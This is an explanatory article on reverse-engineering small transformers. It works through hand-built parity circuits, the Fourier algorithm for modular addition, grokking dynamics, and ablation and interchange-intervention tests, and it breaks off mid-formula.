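# Interpreting the circuits of small transformers: what they show about the process that generated the training data

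## What does it mean to reverse-engineer a small transformer?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network turns inputs into outputs, by examining its weights and internal activity. The weights are the constants in the network's arithmetic. During training, an optimiser repeatedly adjusts them until the outputs fit a set of examples, and nobody writes down the resulting procedure. The transformer is the kind of network behind current language models. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compared explaining a transformer to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. They began with transformers of at most two layers (GPT-3, a large language model of the time, has 96) and hoped that the patterns they found would recur in larger ones.

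*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes reverse engineering as splitting the network into parts, guessing what each part does, and testing the guess. If the guess fails, the researcher revises either the guess or the split. Researchers also work in the opposite direction, starting with a concept the network might use and looking for it in the network's internal activity.

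Researchers usually train small transformers on toy tasks, such as adding numbers on a clock face or predicting the next symbol from a simple random machine. They write the data-generating process for these tasks themselves, meaning the rule, hidden states and randomness that produce the training data, so they can check whether a network has recovered it. They can't check this for a language model because nobody can state the process that produces English text. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) describes 45 transformers trained on sequences with known hidden causes. Probability theory gives the exactly correct prediction for these sequences, so the experimenters could keep the version of each network that came closest to it. Each network has only 4,051 parameters, few enough to plot every one. Some tasks also have few possible inputs. For example,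 there are 2,046 strings of 0s and 1s between one and ten symbols long, and a laptop can run a small network on all of them.

### One input through one layer

The parity of a string of 0s and 1s is whether its number of 1s is odd or even. The string 1, 0, 1, 1 has three 1s, so its parity is odd. A one-layer transformer simple enough to work through by hand can compute the parity of any string of four symbols. The weights below are made up for this example, and training would produce messier ones.

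The embedding is a table that turns each symbol into a vector. Here the symbol 1 becomes (1, 0, 0) and the symbol 0 becomes (0, 0, 0). Each of the four positions now holds a vector, and this vector is the residual stream: every later layer reads from it and adds to it. (Most transformers also add information about position. Parity does not depend on order, so this one can do without.)

An attention head moves information between positions. It computes a "query" vector at the receiving position and a "key" vector at every position it can read from, and scores each query-key pair by their dot product. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The head then uses these weights to average the "value" vectors, and adds the result to the residual stream at the receiving position. In the example, the query and key weights are all zero, so the scores are equal and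 the last position gives each of the four positions a weight of 1/4. The value at each position is the first entry of its vector, so the average is (1 + 0 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.75. The head multiplies this by 4 and adds the result, 3, to the second entry. The vector at the last position is now (1, 3, 0), and its second entry is the number of 1s.

The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, comes next and works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, adds constants, sets negative results to zero and multiplies by a second matrix. Four hidden units are enough here. They compute max(0, n), max(0, n − 1), max(0, n − 2) and max(0, n − 3) from the count n, and the second matrix combines these with weights 1, −2, 2 and −2. The total is 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 as n runs from 0 to 4. For n = 3 it is 3 − 4 + 2 − 0 = 1, which the MLP adds to the third entry, giving (1, 3, 1).

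Last, the unembedding turns the final vector into logits, one score for each possible answer. In this example, the logit for "odd" is 10 times the third entry minus 5, and the logit for "even" is the negative of that. The third entry is 1, so the scores are 5 and −5, and a softmax converts them into a probability above 99.99% for "odd".

In symbols, if h is the residual stream after the embedding, the layer computes

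h′ = h + Attention(h), then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′),

so the final vector is a plain sum of what the embedding, the head and the MLP contributed. That additivity is a large part of why transformers are open to this kind of analysis, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out. It also lets a researcher reason about what a part cannot do. Without attention heads nothing passes between positions, and Elhage and colleagues observed that a transformer with no layers can at best learn which symbol tends to follow the current one, as "Obama" follows "Barack". MLPs gave them more trouble. They left them out of most of their analysis, and called this a major weakness of the work.

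The same example illustrates four more terms. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections said to carry out a given computation. In this example, it is the head, the four hidden units and the path between them. A probe is a simple model, usually linear, that researchers train to read a variable from a network's activations (the numbers inside it on a given input). Here, a probe that copies the second entry reads off the count. Ablation replaces a component's output with zero, an average, or its value on another input, to see what depends on it. With the head's output set to zero, the network outputs "even" for every input. An interchange intervention gives a component the activation it has on a second input, to test whether the network's output changes as the explanation predicts. If the head supplies the count, replacing its output on 1, 0, 1, 1 with its output on 1,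 0, 0, 1 should change the result to "even", and it does.

### Two procedures for the same answers

You can compute parity either by counting the 1s or by keeping a single bit that starts at 0 and flips at every 1.

| Symbol read | Flipping: the stored bit | Counting: number of 1s so far | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | odd |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | odd |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | even |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | odd |

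The last column is the same for both procedures, on this string and every other string, but they store different values along the way. After the fourth symbol, the counter holds a 3, while the flipper holds a 1 and has no record of how many 1s there were.

Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2024), in *ALTA*, wrote both procedures as programs and compiled them into transformer weights. The flipping program handles one position per layer, while the counting program needs only one layer, and both were perfectly accurate. They then removed the parts of each program that made no difference on a training set of strings up to 20 symbols long, and tested what was left on strings of 21 to 40 symbols. The trimmed counting program failed on strings with more 1s than any training string, but worked on long strings with few 1s. A trimmed flipping program that identified positions by their absolute number failed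 on every longer string, while one that referred only to the neighbour on the left worked at any length. The hand-built network above has the same weakness as the trimmed counting program. On five 1s, the average is 1, the head adds 4, and the network wrongly answers "even".

When Shaw and colleagues trained ordinary transformers on only inputs and answers, the networks failed in the same pattern as the trimmed counter. This makes it likely that the networks count, but doesn't prove it, because the evidence comes from their behaviour and not their weights.

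The procedure a network learns may not be the one that generated its training data. A script that flips a bit and a script that counts can produce identical training labels. Nothing in the data then favours either procedure, so the one the network learns must depend partly on its architecture and training.

### Same outputs, same hidden variables, same steps

The statement that a network "has learned the process" can mean that its outputs match those of the process, that it represents the same hidden variables, or that it computes by the same steps. People often assume that a network whose outputs match also computes by the same steps.

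Matching outputs are the easiest to establish, and *Towards a Measure of Algorithm Similarity* (2025) ranks this as the weakest form of equivalence between algorithms. If the set of inputs is finite, comparing every output shows whether two algorithms match, but infinitely many different algorithms will pass. If the set is infinite, no general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs match, so a researcher tests a sample. The trimmed parity programs show how much the result depends on which strings the sample contains. If the process is random, the researcher compares the network's probabilities with the correct ones.

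Showing that a network represents a hidden variable requires access to its activations. A successful probe is a start, but Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) stress in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* that probing shows only that information is present. To test whether the network uses that information, researchers intervene by overwriting activations and checking whether the prediction changes. In the hand-built network, for example, the first entry of the final vector still holds the last symbol of the string. A probe would read that symbol with perfect accuracy, but changing the entry at that point would not change the answer.

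Evidence about a network's steps must show which intermediate results appear, where, and in what order. For parity, one could overwrite the running parity at the second position with its opposite. This would change every later answer in a flipping network, but it would not change the last answer in the one-layer counter, because the last position uses the symbols directly.

Li, Guo and Andreas ran tests of this sort on a harder task, with transformers of a range of sizes, not all of them small. The input is a series of shuffles of a few objects, and the network must give the arrangement after each one. They first predicted what each layer would compute under several candidate algorithms. An algorithm that applies one shuffle per layer would have the arrangement for two of eight positions in the sequence by the second layer. An algorithm that merges neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then merges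 the pairs, would have it for four positions by the second layer and all eight by the third. The networks fitted the pairing pattern, or a variant that first works out whether the total number of two-object swaps is even or odd. The researchers found no evidence of step-by-step simulation. So although the process that generated the data applies shuffles one at a time, the networks reach the same arrangements through intermediate results that the process never produces.

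Cognitive scientists made a similar distinction decades ago about models of the mind. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Zenon Pylyshyn called two systems weakly equivalent if they compute the same input–output function, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm, running on the same basic operations. David Marr's levels of analysis, also commonly cited, separate what problem a system solves, how it solves it, and how the solution is physically realised. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) attributes much of the confusion over whether networks learn the same thing to comparisons that mix these levels.

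The third level matters in practice because circuits can differ even where the algorithms may be the same. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 recurrent networks, which take in one symbol at a time and carry a vector forward, on running parity. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. The researchers then used interchange interventions to find the smallest set of units that carries the parity, requiring success more than 90% of the time. The set had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. The circuits therefore differ, but the networks may still follow the same steps, since some may spread the same bit over more units.

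### World models

Debates over what networks learn often use the phrase "world model", but *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) notes that it has no precise definition. In reinforcement learning, the phrase usually covers both the states of an environment and the effects of actions on them. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) proposed a narrower definition that covers only states and can be tested by experiment.

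Let w be a state of the world, α(w) the data that the network receives about it, and f₁(α(w)) the network's activations at some layer. The activations contain a world model if there is a simple function g of the activations and a simple summary φ of the world such that

g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

for every w, at least to a good approximation. For a robot vacuum cleaner, w might be the actual living room and φ(w) the robot's place on a floor plan; g would then be a probe that reads that place from the activations. Both functions must be simple, because with an arbitrarily complicated g almost anything would qualify.

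Li and colleagues add conditions to exclude trivial cases. The model is "learned" if no equally simple function could compute it directly from the input data, and "emergent" if none could compute it from the output. In the parity network, each condition excludes one candidate. The count of 1s is the sum of the input symbols, which a linear probe could compute from the raw string, so it is not learned. The parity is not a linear function of the symbols, but it is the network's output, so it is not emergent.

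None of this yet shows that the network uses the model. That requires a separate, causal condition, which is that some aspect of the output must be predictable from g's reading, even after a researcher has altered the activations. If the reading determines the whole output, the model is "causally complete". This is a demanding standard for a large language model, but they suggest that a small network trained on modular addition may meet it.

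Under this definition, whether a network has a world model depends only on its internals, so perfect accuracy does not imply one. For example, a program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe by looking up move sequences in a table, but it would be odd to say that the table contains a model of the game. Some researchers disagree with this definition and test for world models through behaviour alone.

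### Dynamics of the data and dynamics of training

"Dynamics" also has two meanings in this literature. It can mean how the data-generating process moves from state to state, or how the network's weights change as it learns, which is called training dynamics. Parity has very simple dynamics in the first sense, with two states that switch at every 1 and stay the same at every 0.

In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) trained a recurrent network of 100 units on every string of up to ten symbols. They treated each distinct activation vector as a state and drew the state diagram repeatedly during training. At first the network had few states and gave random answers. Then the diagram grew into a tree with a separate state for each string, which fits the training data but doesn't generalize to longer strings. About when the training error reached zero, states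 began to merge, until a finite number remained and every further symbol led back to one of them. From then on the network was right on strings of every length they tried, up to 10,000 symbols.

Their explanation is that when two strings require the same answers whatever follows, moving their activation vectors together can be the quickest way for the optimiser to reduce the error. All 103,460 pairs that merged met this condition. Changes in the weights cause these mergers during training, whereas the switch between odd and even is part of the task and happens at every 1 while the weights stay fixed.

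## What algorithm does a transformer trained on modular addition run?

Parity is addition modulo 2, the remainder when the sum of the symbols is divided by 2. Addition with a larger modulus works like a clock, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. Modular addition became the standard test case for reverse engineering after *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) showed how a one-layer transformer does it.

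Their network adds modulo P = 113. Its input is a, b and an equals sign, and at the equals sign it outputs a logit for each of the 113 possible answers c. It has four attention heads and an MLP with 512 hidden units. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. Each training step used the whole training set, so one step is one epoch (a full pass through the data). The optimiser also applied weight decay with strength 1, which at their settings shrinks every weight by 0.1% per step.

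The network soon got every training pair right, but its accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low for thousands of epochs before rising to nearly 100% after about 10,000. Alethea Power and colleagues first reported this kind of late jump, known as grokking, in 2022.

### Adding by rotation

If the numbers 0 to P − 1 are spaced evenly around a circle, adding b means turning by b steps, and a turn that goes past P − 1 continues from 0. The steps can also be longer. At frequency k, each step is k/P of a full turn, so x is at the angle w_k·x, where w_k = 2πk/P.

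Nanda and colleagues call the network's algorithm Fourier multiplication. It has four steps:

1. The embedding turns a into cos(w_k a) and sin(w_k a), and does the same for b, at a handful of frequencies.
2. Write A for the angle w_k·a and B for the angle w_k·b. The attention heads and the MLP combine their cosines and sines into those of A + B, the angle of the sum:
   cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B
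   sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B
3. The output weights compare the result with the angle C = w_k·c of each candidate answer c:
   cos(A + B − C) = cos(A + B)cos C + sin(A + B)sin C
4. The logit for c is a weighted sum of these cosines over the frequencies:
   logit(c) ≈ Σ α_k cos(w_k(a+b−c))

A matrix of fixed weights can carry out step 3, because cos C and sin C are constants for any given c. Step 2 is harder because the network has to multiply two quantities that both depend on the input.

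Take P = 7, a = 5 and b = 4, with the single frequency k = 1. The embedding gives a cosine and sine of (−0.22, −0.97) for 5 and (−0.90, −0.43) for 4. The cosine of the sum is (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22, and the sine is (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) = 0.97. That is the point on the circle where 2 sits, and 5 + 4 = 9 does leave a remainder of 2. Step 3 then scores every candidate:

| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
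|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cos(w(a+b−c)) | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

With P = 113, a single frequency still ranks the right answer first, because 113 is prime and no two numbers land on the same point, but the points are so close together that the margin is tiny. At frequency 14, an answer that is 8 away from the right one scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is one step short of a full turn. At frequency 35 the same answer scores about −0.99, so adding the two waves rules it out. An answer 16 away scores above 0.96 at both frequencies, so another frequency, 52, is needed to separate it from the right answer. The network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weights, those five waves add up to 5 at the right answer and to no more than about 2.6 at any other.

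The script that labelled the training pairs adds two integers and takes a remainder. Fourier multiplication gives the same answers without doing either, because 113 equally spaced rotations combine in the same way as numbers added modulo 113. A network that runs this algorithm has therefore captured the structure of the rule, but it goes through intermediate values that the script never computes.

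### The evidence in the weights

The first sign that the model used waves, which are not mentioned in its training data, came from a Fourier transform of its embedding. A Fourier transform rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. An arbitrary embedding would need all 56 frequencies available modulo 113, but the trained embedding had sizeable components at only six. The later layers used five of those, which Nanda and colleagues named the key frequencies.

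They then looked at how the hidden units affect the logits. Multiplying the MLP's output matrix by the unembedding gives a single matrix from the 512 hidden units to the 113 logits. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency, reproduce this matrix with an error below 0.55% of its size. Each direction reads off a weighted sum of the hidden units, so the researchers could check what that sum contains. For the cosine at frequency 14 it is

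44.6 cos(w₁₄a)cos(w₁₄b) − 43.6 sin(w₁₄a)sin(w₁₄b),

which is very nearly 44.1 cos(w₁₄(a+b)), as the identity in step 2 requires. Across the ten directions, a single term of this form explains between 93% and 98% of the variance.

The formula in step 4, with five fitted coefficients, explains 95% of the variance in the 1.4 million logits over all inputs. When the researchers replaced the logits with the formula's values, the test loss (the average negative log probability of the right answer) fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. So the 5% that the formula leaves out was, if anything, making the model's predictions slightly worse.

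The activations of individual hidden units are also consistent with this algorithm. For 433 of the 512 units, a degree-two polynomial in the sines and cosines of one key frequency explains over 85% of the variance. Replacing all 433 with their polynomials raised the loss by only 3%.

The most direct test was ablation. Removing any one key frequency from the logits raised the loss sharply, and keeping only the key frequencies lowered it by 70%. When the researchers deleted the ten directions from the MLP's output, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.7 of a uniform guess.

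Four more networks, trained from other random starting weights, used the same algorithm, each with a different set of three or four key frequencies. Two-layer transformers and networks trained on the moduli 53 and 109 also used this algorithm. The cosine formula fit less closely when the researchers regularised the networks with dropout, which switches off random hidden units during training. It explained between 71% and 89% of the variance in those networks' logits.

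*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) accounts for modular multiplication with the addition algorithm in different coordinates. Modulo a prime, every non-zero number is a power of some fixed number, and multiplying two numbers adds their exponents. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 = 3² and 6 = 3³, so 2 × 6 = 3⁵ = 5. A network can therefore put the exponents on the circle and rotate as before. A Fourier transform over the original numbers can hide this simple circuit, because it spreads a wave in the exponents equally across every non-zero frequency. That would explain why *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues, 2024) found that networks trained on multiplication use all frequencies about equally, while those trained on addition use a few, a difference that at first suggested multiplication needed another circuit.

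### Three phases of training

Once they knew the final circuit, Nanda and colleagues measured how much of it was present earlier in training. *Restricted loss* is the loss when only the key-frequency waves in a + b remain in the logits, and it shows how well the circuit would do alone. *Excluded loss* is the training loss with only those waves removed. Removing them should barely change the loss of a network that has memorised its training pairs, because a lookup table doesn't have to concentrate on five frequencies.

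| Phase | Epochs | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Training loss and excluded loss both fall. Restricted loss stays high, so the network is not yet using the key frequencies. |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall. Training and test loss barely move. |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Restricted loss keeps falling, the weights shrink sharply, and test loss suddenly drops. |

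On this account, test accuracy jumps late because the remains of the lookup table overwhelm the output of a circuit that already works, until weight decay removes them. The other four networks had also memorised their data by about epoch 1,400, though their later phases came at different times.

Some measurements show the circuit appearing closer to the jump. *Topological Signatures of Grokking* (2026) repeated the analysis modulo 197, using accuracy instead of loss, and found that the restricted and excluded accuracies closely track test accuracy. Loss can improve while the top-ranked answer is still wrong, so the choice of measure affects how early the circuit seems to appear.

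### What selects the rule over the lookup table?

A lookup table and the general rule fit the training pairs equally well, so fit alone cannot explain why the transformer learns the rule. Nanda and colleagues pointed to weight decay and the amount of data. A lookup table grows with the number of pairs it has to store, while the rule stays the same size. With enough pairs, the rule needs smaller weights than the table, so weight decay favours it. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* attributes a similar explanation to Varma and colleagues (2023), in which the general circuit prevails because it produces larger logits for the same size of weights.

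Their experiments with the amount of training data fit this. Networks trained on 60% or more of the pairs generalised at once, while those trained on 10% or 20% had not generalised after 40,000 epochs. For addition modulo 53, which has far fewer pairs to memorise, the network needed a weight decay of 5 to generalise. Without regularisation, the transformers never grokked and their excluded loss did not rise, which suggests that the circuit never formed.

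Weight decay isn't necessary for grokking in general, although Nanda and colleagues' one-layer transformers needed either weight decay or dropout. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) describes MLPs that grok modular addition without weight decay and learn similarly sparse frequencies. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports late generalisation on modular arithmetic while the weights grow throughout training, which is hard to reconcile with a cleanup phase driven by shrinking weights. In the mathematical model in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026), generalisation can come late without weight decay, although regularisation determines whether the network can reach a given test accuracy.

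It also doesn't explain why the rule takes the form of waves. In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) derived the wave form from the training data, for a two-layer network without attention that starts with small weights. Early in training, the weight updates for each value of a depend mainly on which b and c occur with it. In modular addition, c is always b moved a places round the circle. A wave moved round the circle is still a wave of the same frequency, so each frequency develops almost independently of the others.

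Let u, v and w be the strength of one frequency in a hidden unit's input weights for a, its input weights for b, and its output weights. Once their phases line up,

du/dt ≈ C·v·w − λu,

where C is a positive constant and λ is the strength of weight decay. The equations for v and w have the same form. If all three strengths equal x, the growth rate is Cx² − λx, which is positive only when x is above λ/C. Frequencies that start below this threshold die out, and those above it grow faster and faster, so that one comes to dominate each surviving unit. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, compare this to a lottery: each frequency draws its starting strength and phase at random, and the best ticket wins. That would explain why every random start leads to different key frequencies.

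Wang and colleagues tested the threshold on networks trained on 80% of all pairs, with random labels on a tenth of the training pairs. Without weight decay, the network fitted every training label, including the random ones, and got no test pair right. At λ = 0.0001 it still fitted the random labels but also generalised. At 0.0005 it generalised without fitting the random labels, and at 0.001 it failed to converge. The derivation is approximate and covers only the start of training, but it shows how the rule behind the data can favour waves before the network has learned anything. The list of training pairs already contains the regularity, and gradient descent amplifies it.

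### How early is the structure there?

Several studies from 2026 examined networks that had memorised their training pairs but failed on new ones. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) trained networks to add modulo 97. The networks had no attention and a single hidden layer of 256 ReLU units, which set negative values to zero. Some of the networks had wrong labels on up to 30% of their training pairs. At 30%, the trained networks got only 0.40% of unseen pairs right, which is worse than guessing.

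Swaroop then kept only each hidden unit's strongest frequency, the phases of its input waves, and the phase of its output wave, and rebuilt the network from ideal waves with those frequencies and phases. The rebuilt networks got 95.8% right. He also rebuilt networks trained on clean labels, as they were when they first reached 99% training accuracy. These networks got 0% of unseen pairs right before rebuilding and 85.2% after.

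Part of this gain comes from the rebuilding, which gives every unit a single clean frequency and the same strength. Rebuilding alone isn't enough, since random weights put through the same procedure score about 1 in 97. When Swaroop kept the learned strengths and biases, the rebuilt versions from the memorisation stage scored between 37% and 63%. This suggests that the networks had largely learned the frequencies and phases by then but had not yet balanced the units. The procedure can also miss existing structure. Networks with a different activation function, tanh, generalised to 99.6%, but their rebuilt versions scored 0.8%, because many of their output waves are shifted half a turn from their positions in the other networks.

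The input weights in his ReLU networks also formed nearly square waves, staying close to one of two values and switching abruptly between them, whereas Nanda and colleagues had found smooth waves. In networks that Swaroop built by hand with 256 ReLU units, square input waves did slightly better than cosines, at 98.5% against 97.9%. However, He and colleagues found cosines in ReLU networks trained on every pair modulo 23, so the shape seems to depend on the set-up even when the activation function is the same.

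Other measurements also show that hidden features improve before test accuracy does. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) trained MLPs and transformers on several tasks, including addition modulo 113. They examined a network's final matrix (the readout) separately from the features that feed into it, and measured how well those features separate the different answers. Between 5% and 50% of the total improvement in this separation on test inputs came before test accuracy began to rise. Until then, the readout was adapting mainly to the training pairs.

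In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) fitted a new readout to the features of networks with one hidden layer, using only the training pairs. The new readout reached 90% accuracy on unseen pairs more than 3,000 updates before the network did. The training loss varied by less than 8% over that period.

The evidence is weaker for transformers. *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation-Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* (2026) fitted new readouts to five transformers at the memorisation stage, and none of the readouts got more than 1.12% of held-out pairs right. The same method gave at least 99.4% on the reference networks. Early structure in an MLP is therefore poor evidence for a nearly finished circuit in a transformer. The result doesn't quite contradict Swaroop, who imposed the known form of the solution, whereas a fitted readout has to find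 a solution from the training pairs.

The first version of *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* (2026) described the circuit as complete thousands of steps before grokking, and synchronisation among the circuit's waves as a cause of grokking. The revised version retracts the causal claim, because the experiment behind it changed the weight decay after the waves had synchronised and never manipulated the synchronisation itself.

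Yang (2026), in *Where Grokking Happens*, found that the embedding, attention heads and MLPs all contribute more to predictions on unseen pairs after grokking. In two-layer transformers that add modulo 47, Yang replaced these components' outputs in every combination to measure their contributions before and after grokking. The contributions rose by 0.99, 1.01 and 0.85 bits per unseen example, respectively. At the memorisation stage, attention already contributed more than the MLPs to predictions on the training pairs, which is evidence against the hypothesis that the MLPs memorise first and attention takes over when the network generalises. The key frequencies also became much more important during grokking, especially for unseen pairs. Yang concludes that grokking changes how an existing circuit encodes the numbers, rather than moving the computation from one part of the network to another.

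### Where does the multiplication happen?

The output is known to be a sum of a few waves in a + b − c. Any logits that depend only on how far c is from the right answer can be written as a sum of such waves, so the discovery about this network is that five frequencies are enough. The cosines alone don't show how the network computed them, and step 2, the products of sines and cosines, is still uncertain.

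Attention can produce some of these products. In Nanda and colleagues' network, the weight that a head gives to a is roughly 0.5 + α(cos(wa) − cos(wb)), for some constant α and leaving out similar sine terms, and b gets the rest. Suppose that the head's values carry cos(wa) and cos(wb). Its output is then

½(cos(wa) + cos(wb)) + α(cos(wa) − cos(wb))²,

and the square contains the product cos(wa)cos(wb). But only two of the four heads work like this, at frequencies 35 and 52. The other two have attention patterns that cancel out, and they just amplify all five key frequencies. The products at 14, 41 and 42 must therefore come from the MLP.

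A ReLU doesn't multiply, but a layer of them can have much the same effect. He and colleagues showed this in their networks without attention by swapping the activation function after training. With the absolute value or the square in place of the ReLU, the networks still got every answer right. With functions that have no symmetric part, such as x or x³, accuracy fell to about 4%. What matters is thus the part of the function that treats x and −x alike, and the simplest such function is the square. For a hidden unit with phase φ that squares its input, the contribution to the logit for c is proportional to

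cos²(w(a−b)/2) × [cos(w(a+b−c)) + 2cos(wc+2φ) + cos(w(a+b+c)+4φ)].

The first term in the brackets is the wave that the algorithm needs. The other two are noise that depends on the unit's phase, and they cancel in a sum over many units with evenly spread phases. No single unit in such a network computes the wave, which appears only in the sum.

The factor in front remains after the cancellation and depends on a − b, so each frequency gives a weaker signal for some pairs than for others. When all frequencies are present, the factor also leaves false peaks at 2a and 2b, half as high as the true one. The Fourier multiplication algorithm that Nanda and colleagues described has no such factor. Researchers disagree about whether a given network uses that algorithm, known as the "clock", or a variant nicknamed the "pizza".

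Transformers can also do all the multiplication in the MLP. *Assign and Add* (2026) studied one that adds both plain numbers and variables, and fed its second MLP the sum of what attention passes on for each number, so that no products could come from attention. The output was correct for 99.94% of pairs. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) found a mixture in a different transformer, where attention acts as a weak non-linearity and some units in the first MLP combine separate waves in a and b with a wave in their sum. For Nanda and colleagues' network, the ten read-off directions show that the sine and cosine of w(a+b) are present by the end of the MLP, but not how much of the multiplying attention had already done, or whether the hidden units carry out the trigonometric identity or only approximate its result together.

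## How is a proposed circuit tested, and do the tests favour the right one?

An explanation like the one for modular addition starts as a guess about which components matter and what they compute. Researchers can compare the guess with the network's weights and activations, or change an activation while the network runs and see whether the output changes as predicted. The table lists the common tests, roughly from weakest to strongest.

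| Test | What the researcher changes | Prediction | What a pass rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the weights | Nothing | The weights have the form that the explanation requires | Algorithms that need different weights |
| Probing | Nothing | A simple model can read a variable from the activations | That the information is missing at that point |
| Ablation | A component's output becomes zero, an average, or its value on a random input | The answer suffers if the component matters, and otherwise stays the same | That the component is irrelevant, or that it is needed |
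| Activation patching | A component's output becomes its value on a chosen second input | The answer moves towards the one for the second input | That the component carries nothing that separates the two inputs |
| Interchange intervention | The same swap, made in the network and in the proposed program | The network gives exactly the answer that the program gives | Every explanation that predicts another answer |
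| Causal scrubbing | Many activations at once take their values on inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent | Performance stays the same | That the network relies on differences between those inputs |

The weights determine everything a network does, so a complete reading of them would show whether the proposed circuit is right. In practice researchers read a few matrices and infer the rest, which is why this test is at the top of the table. The parts that are easiest to inspect can also mislead, as Sharkey and colleagues warn about attention patterns. Probing can find information that the network never uses. The remaining tests all alter the network's computation.

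### Removing components

The hand-built parity network, in which one attention head supplies the number of 1s, shows how the three kinds of ablation differ. On the string 1, 0, 1, 1 the head's output is 3. Zero ablation changes this to 0, and the network outputs "even". Mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output, which is 2 over all 16 strings and also gives "even". Over the eight strings that start with 1, the average is 2.5, a count that no string can have. The MLP turns 2.5 into 0.5, and the two answers get equal logits. Resampling ablation uses the head's output on another string drawn at random, so the network gives the correct answer for that other string.

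All three show that the head matters, but only if the test inputs are varied enough. When the head's output is set to zero, the network is still right about every string with an even number of 1s, so a researcher who tested only those strings would conclude that the head does nothing.

The usual argument for resampling is that it better tests the claim that a component is unimportant. People who make that claim rarely mean that the component could be deleted without consequences. Later components may depend on its output having a typical size, even if they don't depend on the information it carries about the current input. Zero and mean ablation can disturb both the size and the information. Resampling substitutes the component's output on another input, which keeps the typical size and breaks only the link with the current input.

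To test a whole circuit, a researcher keeps its connections, ablates all the others and compares the result with the full network. Let p_M(y|x) be the probability that the full network M gives to answer y on input x, and let p_S(y|x) be the probability from the circuit S with everything outside it replaced. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, use the faithfulness score

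F(S) = −E_x[ D_KL( p_M(·|x) ‖ p_S(·|x) ) ], where D_KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_y p(y) log( p(y)/q(y) ).

E_x is the average over test inputs. The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so the best possible score is 0. The full network scores 0 against itself, so a good score is informative only for a circuit that leaves something out. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi et al., 2024) therefore tests whether the circuit preserves the behaviour, whether the behaviour is localised in it, and whether the circuit is minimal.

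Activation patching makes the same substitution as resampling, but the researcher chooses the second input to create a particular contrast. In the parity network, putting the head's output on 1, 0, 0, 1 into a run on 1, 0, 1, 1 changes the answer, so the head must carry something that depends on the third symbol. The patch doesn't show what that something is, because a head that passed on the finished parity would change the answer in the same way. Patching can also produce effects that don't occur in a normal run. Geng and colleagues cite work in which patching part of an activation changed the output through a normally dormant pathway.

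### Predicting the answer after a swap

An interchange intervention is a stricter test than checking whether the output changes in the right direction. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) defines it with two inputs, a base and a source. The model runs on the base, but with chosen variables set to the values they would have on the source. The researcher does this to both the network and the proposed program, then checks whether their answers match. Atticus Geiger and colleagues built a general method on this comparison in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021).

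Adding three numbers x, y and z makes a good example. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* uses the inputs 1, 3, 5, which add up to 9, and 4, 5, 6, which add up to 15. Suppose a researcher thinks that the network first computes x + y, holds the result in a certain set of activations, and then adds z. With 1, 3, 5 as the base, the researcher gives those activations the values they have on 4, 5, 6. The intermediate sum becomes 4 + 5 = 9, z is still 5, and the network should answer 14, which is wrong for both inputs. Other ideas about the same activations predict other answers:

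| What the activations hold | Predicted answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| x + y | 9 + 5 = 14 |
| x + z | 10 + 3 = 13 |
| y + z | 11 + 1 = 12 |
| x + y + z | 15 |
| Nothing that affects the answer | 9 |

Without the swap, all five give the same correct sums, so no amount of ordinary testing could separate them.

In symbols, let N be the chosen activations and V the program's variable. The program is a causal abstraction of the network, as far as this variable goes, if

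Network(b, with N set to N(s)) = Program(b, with V set to V(s))

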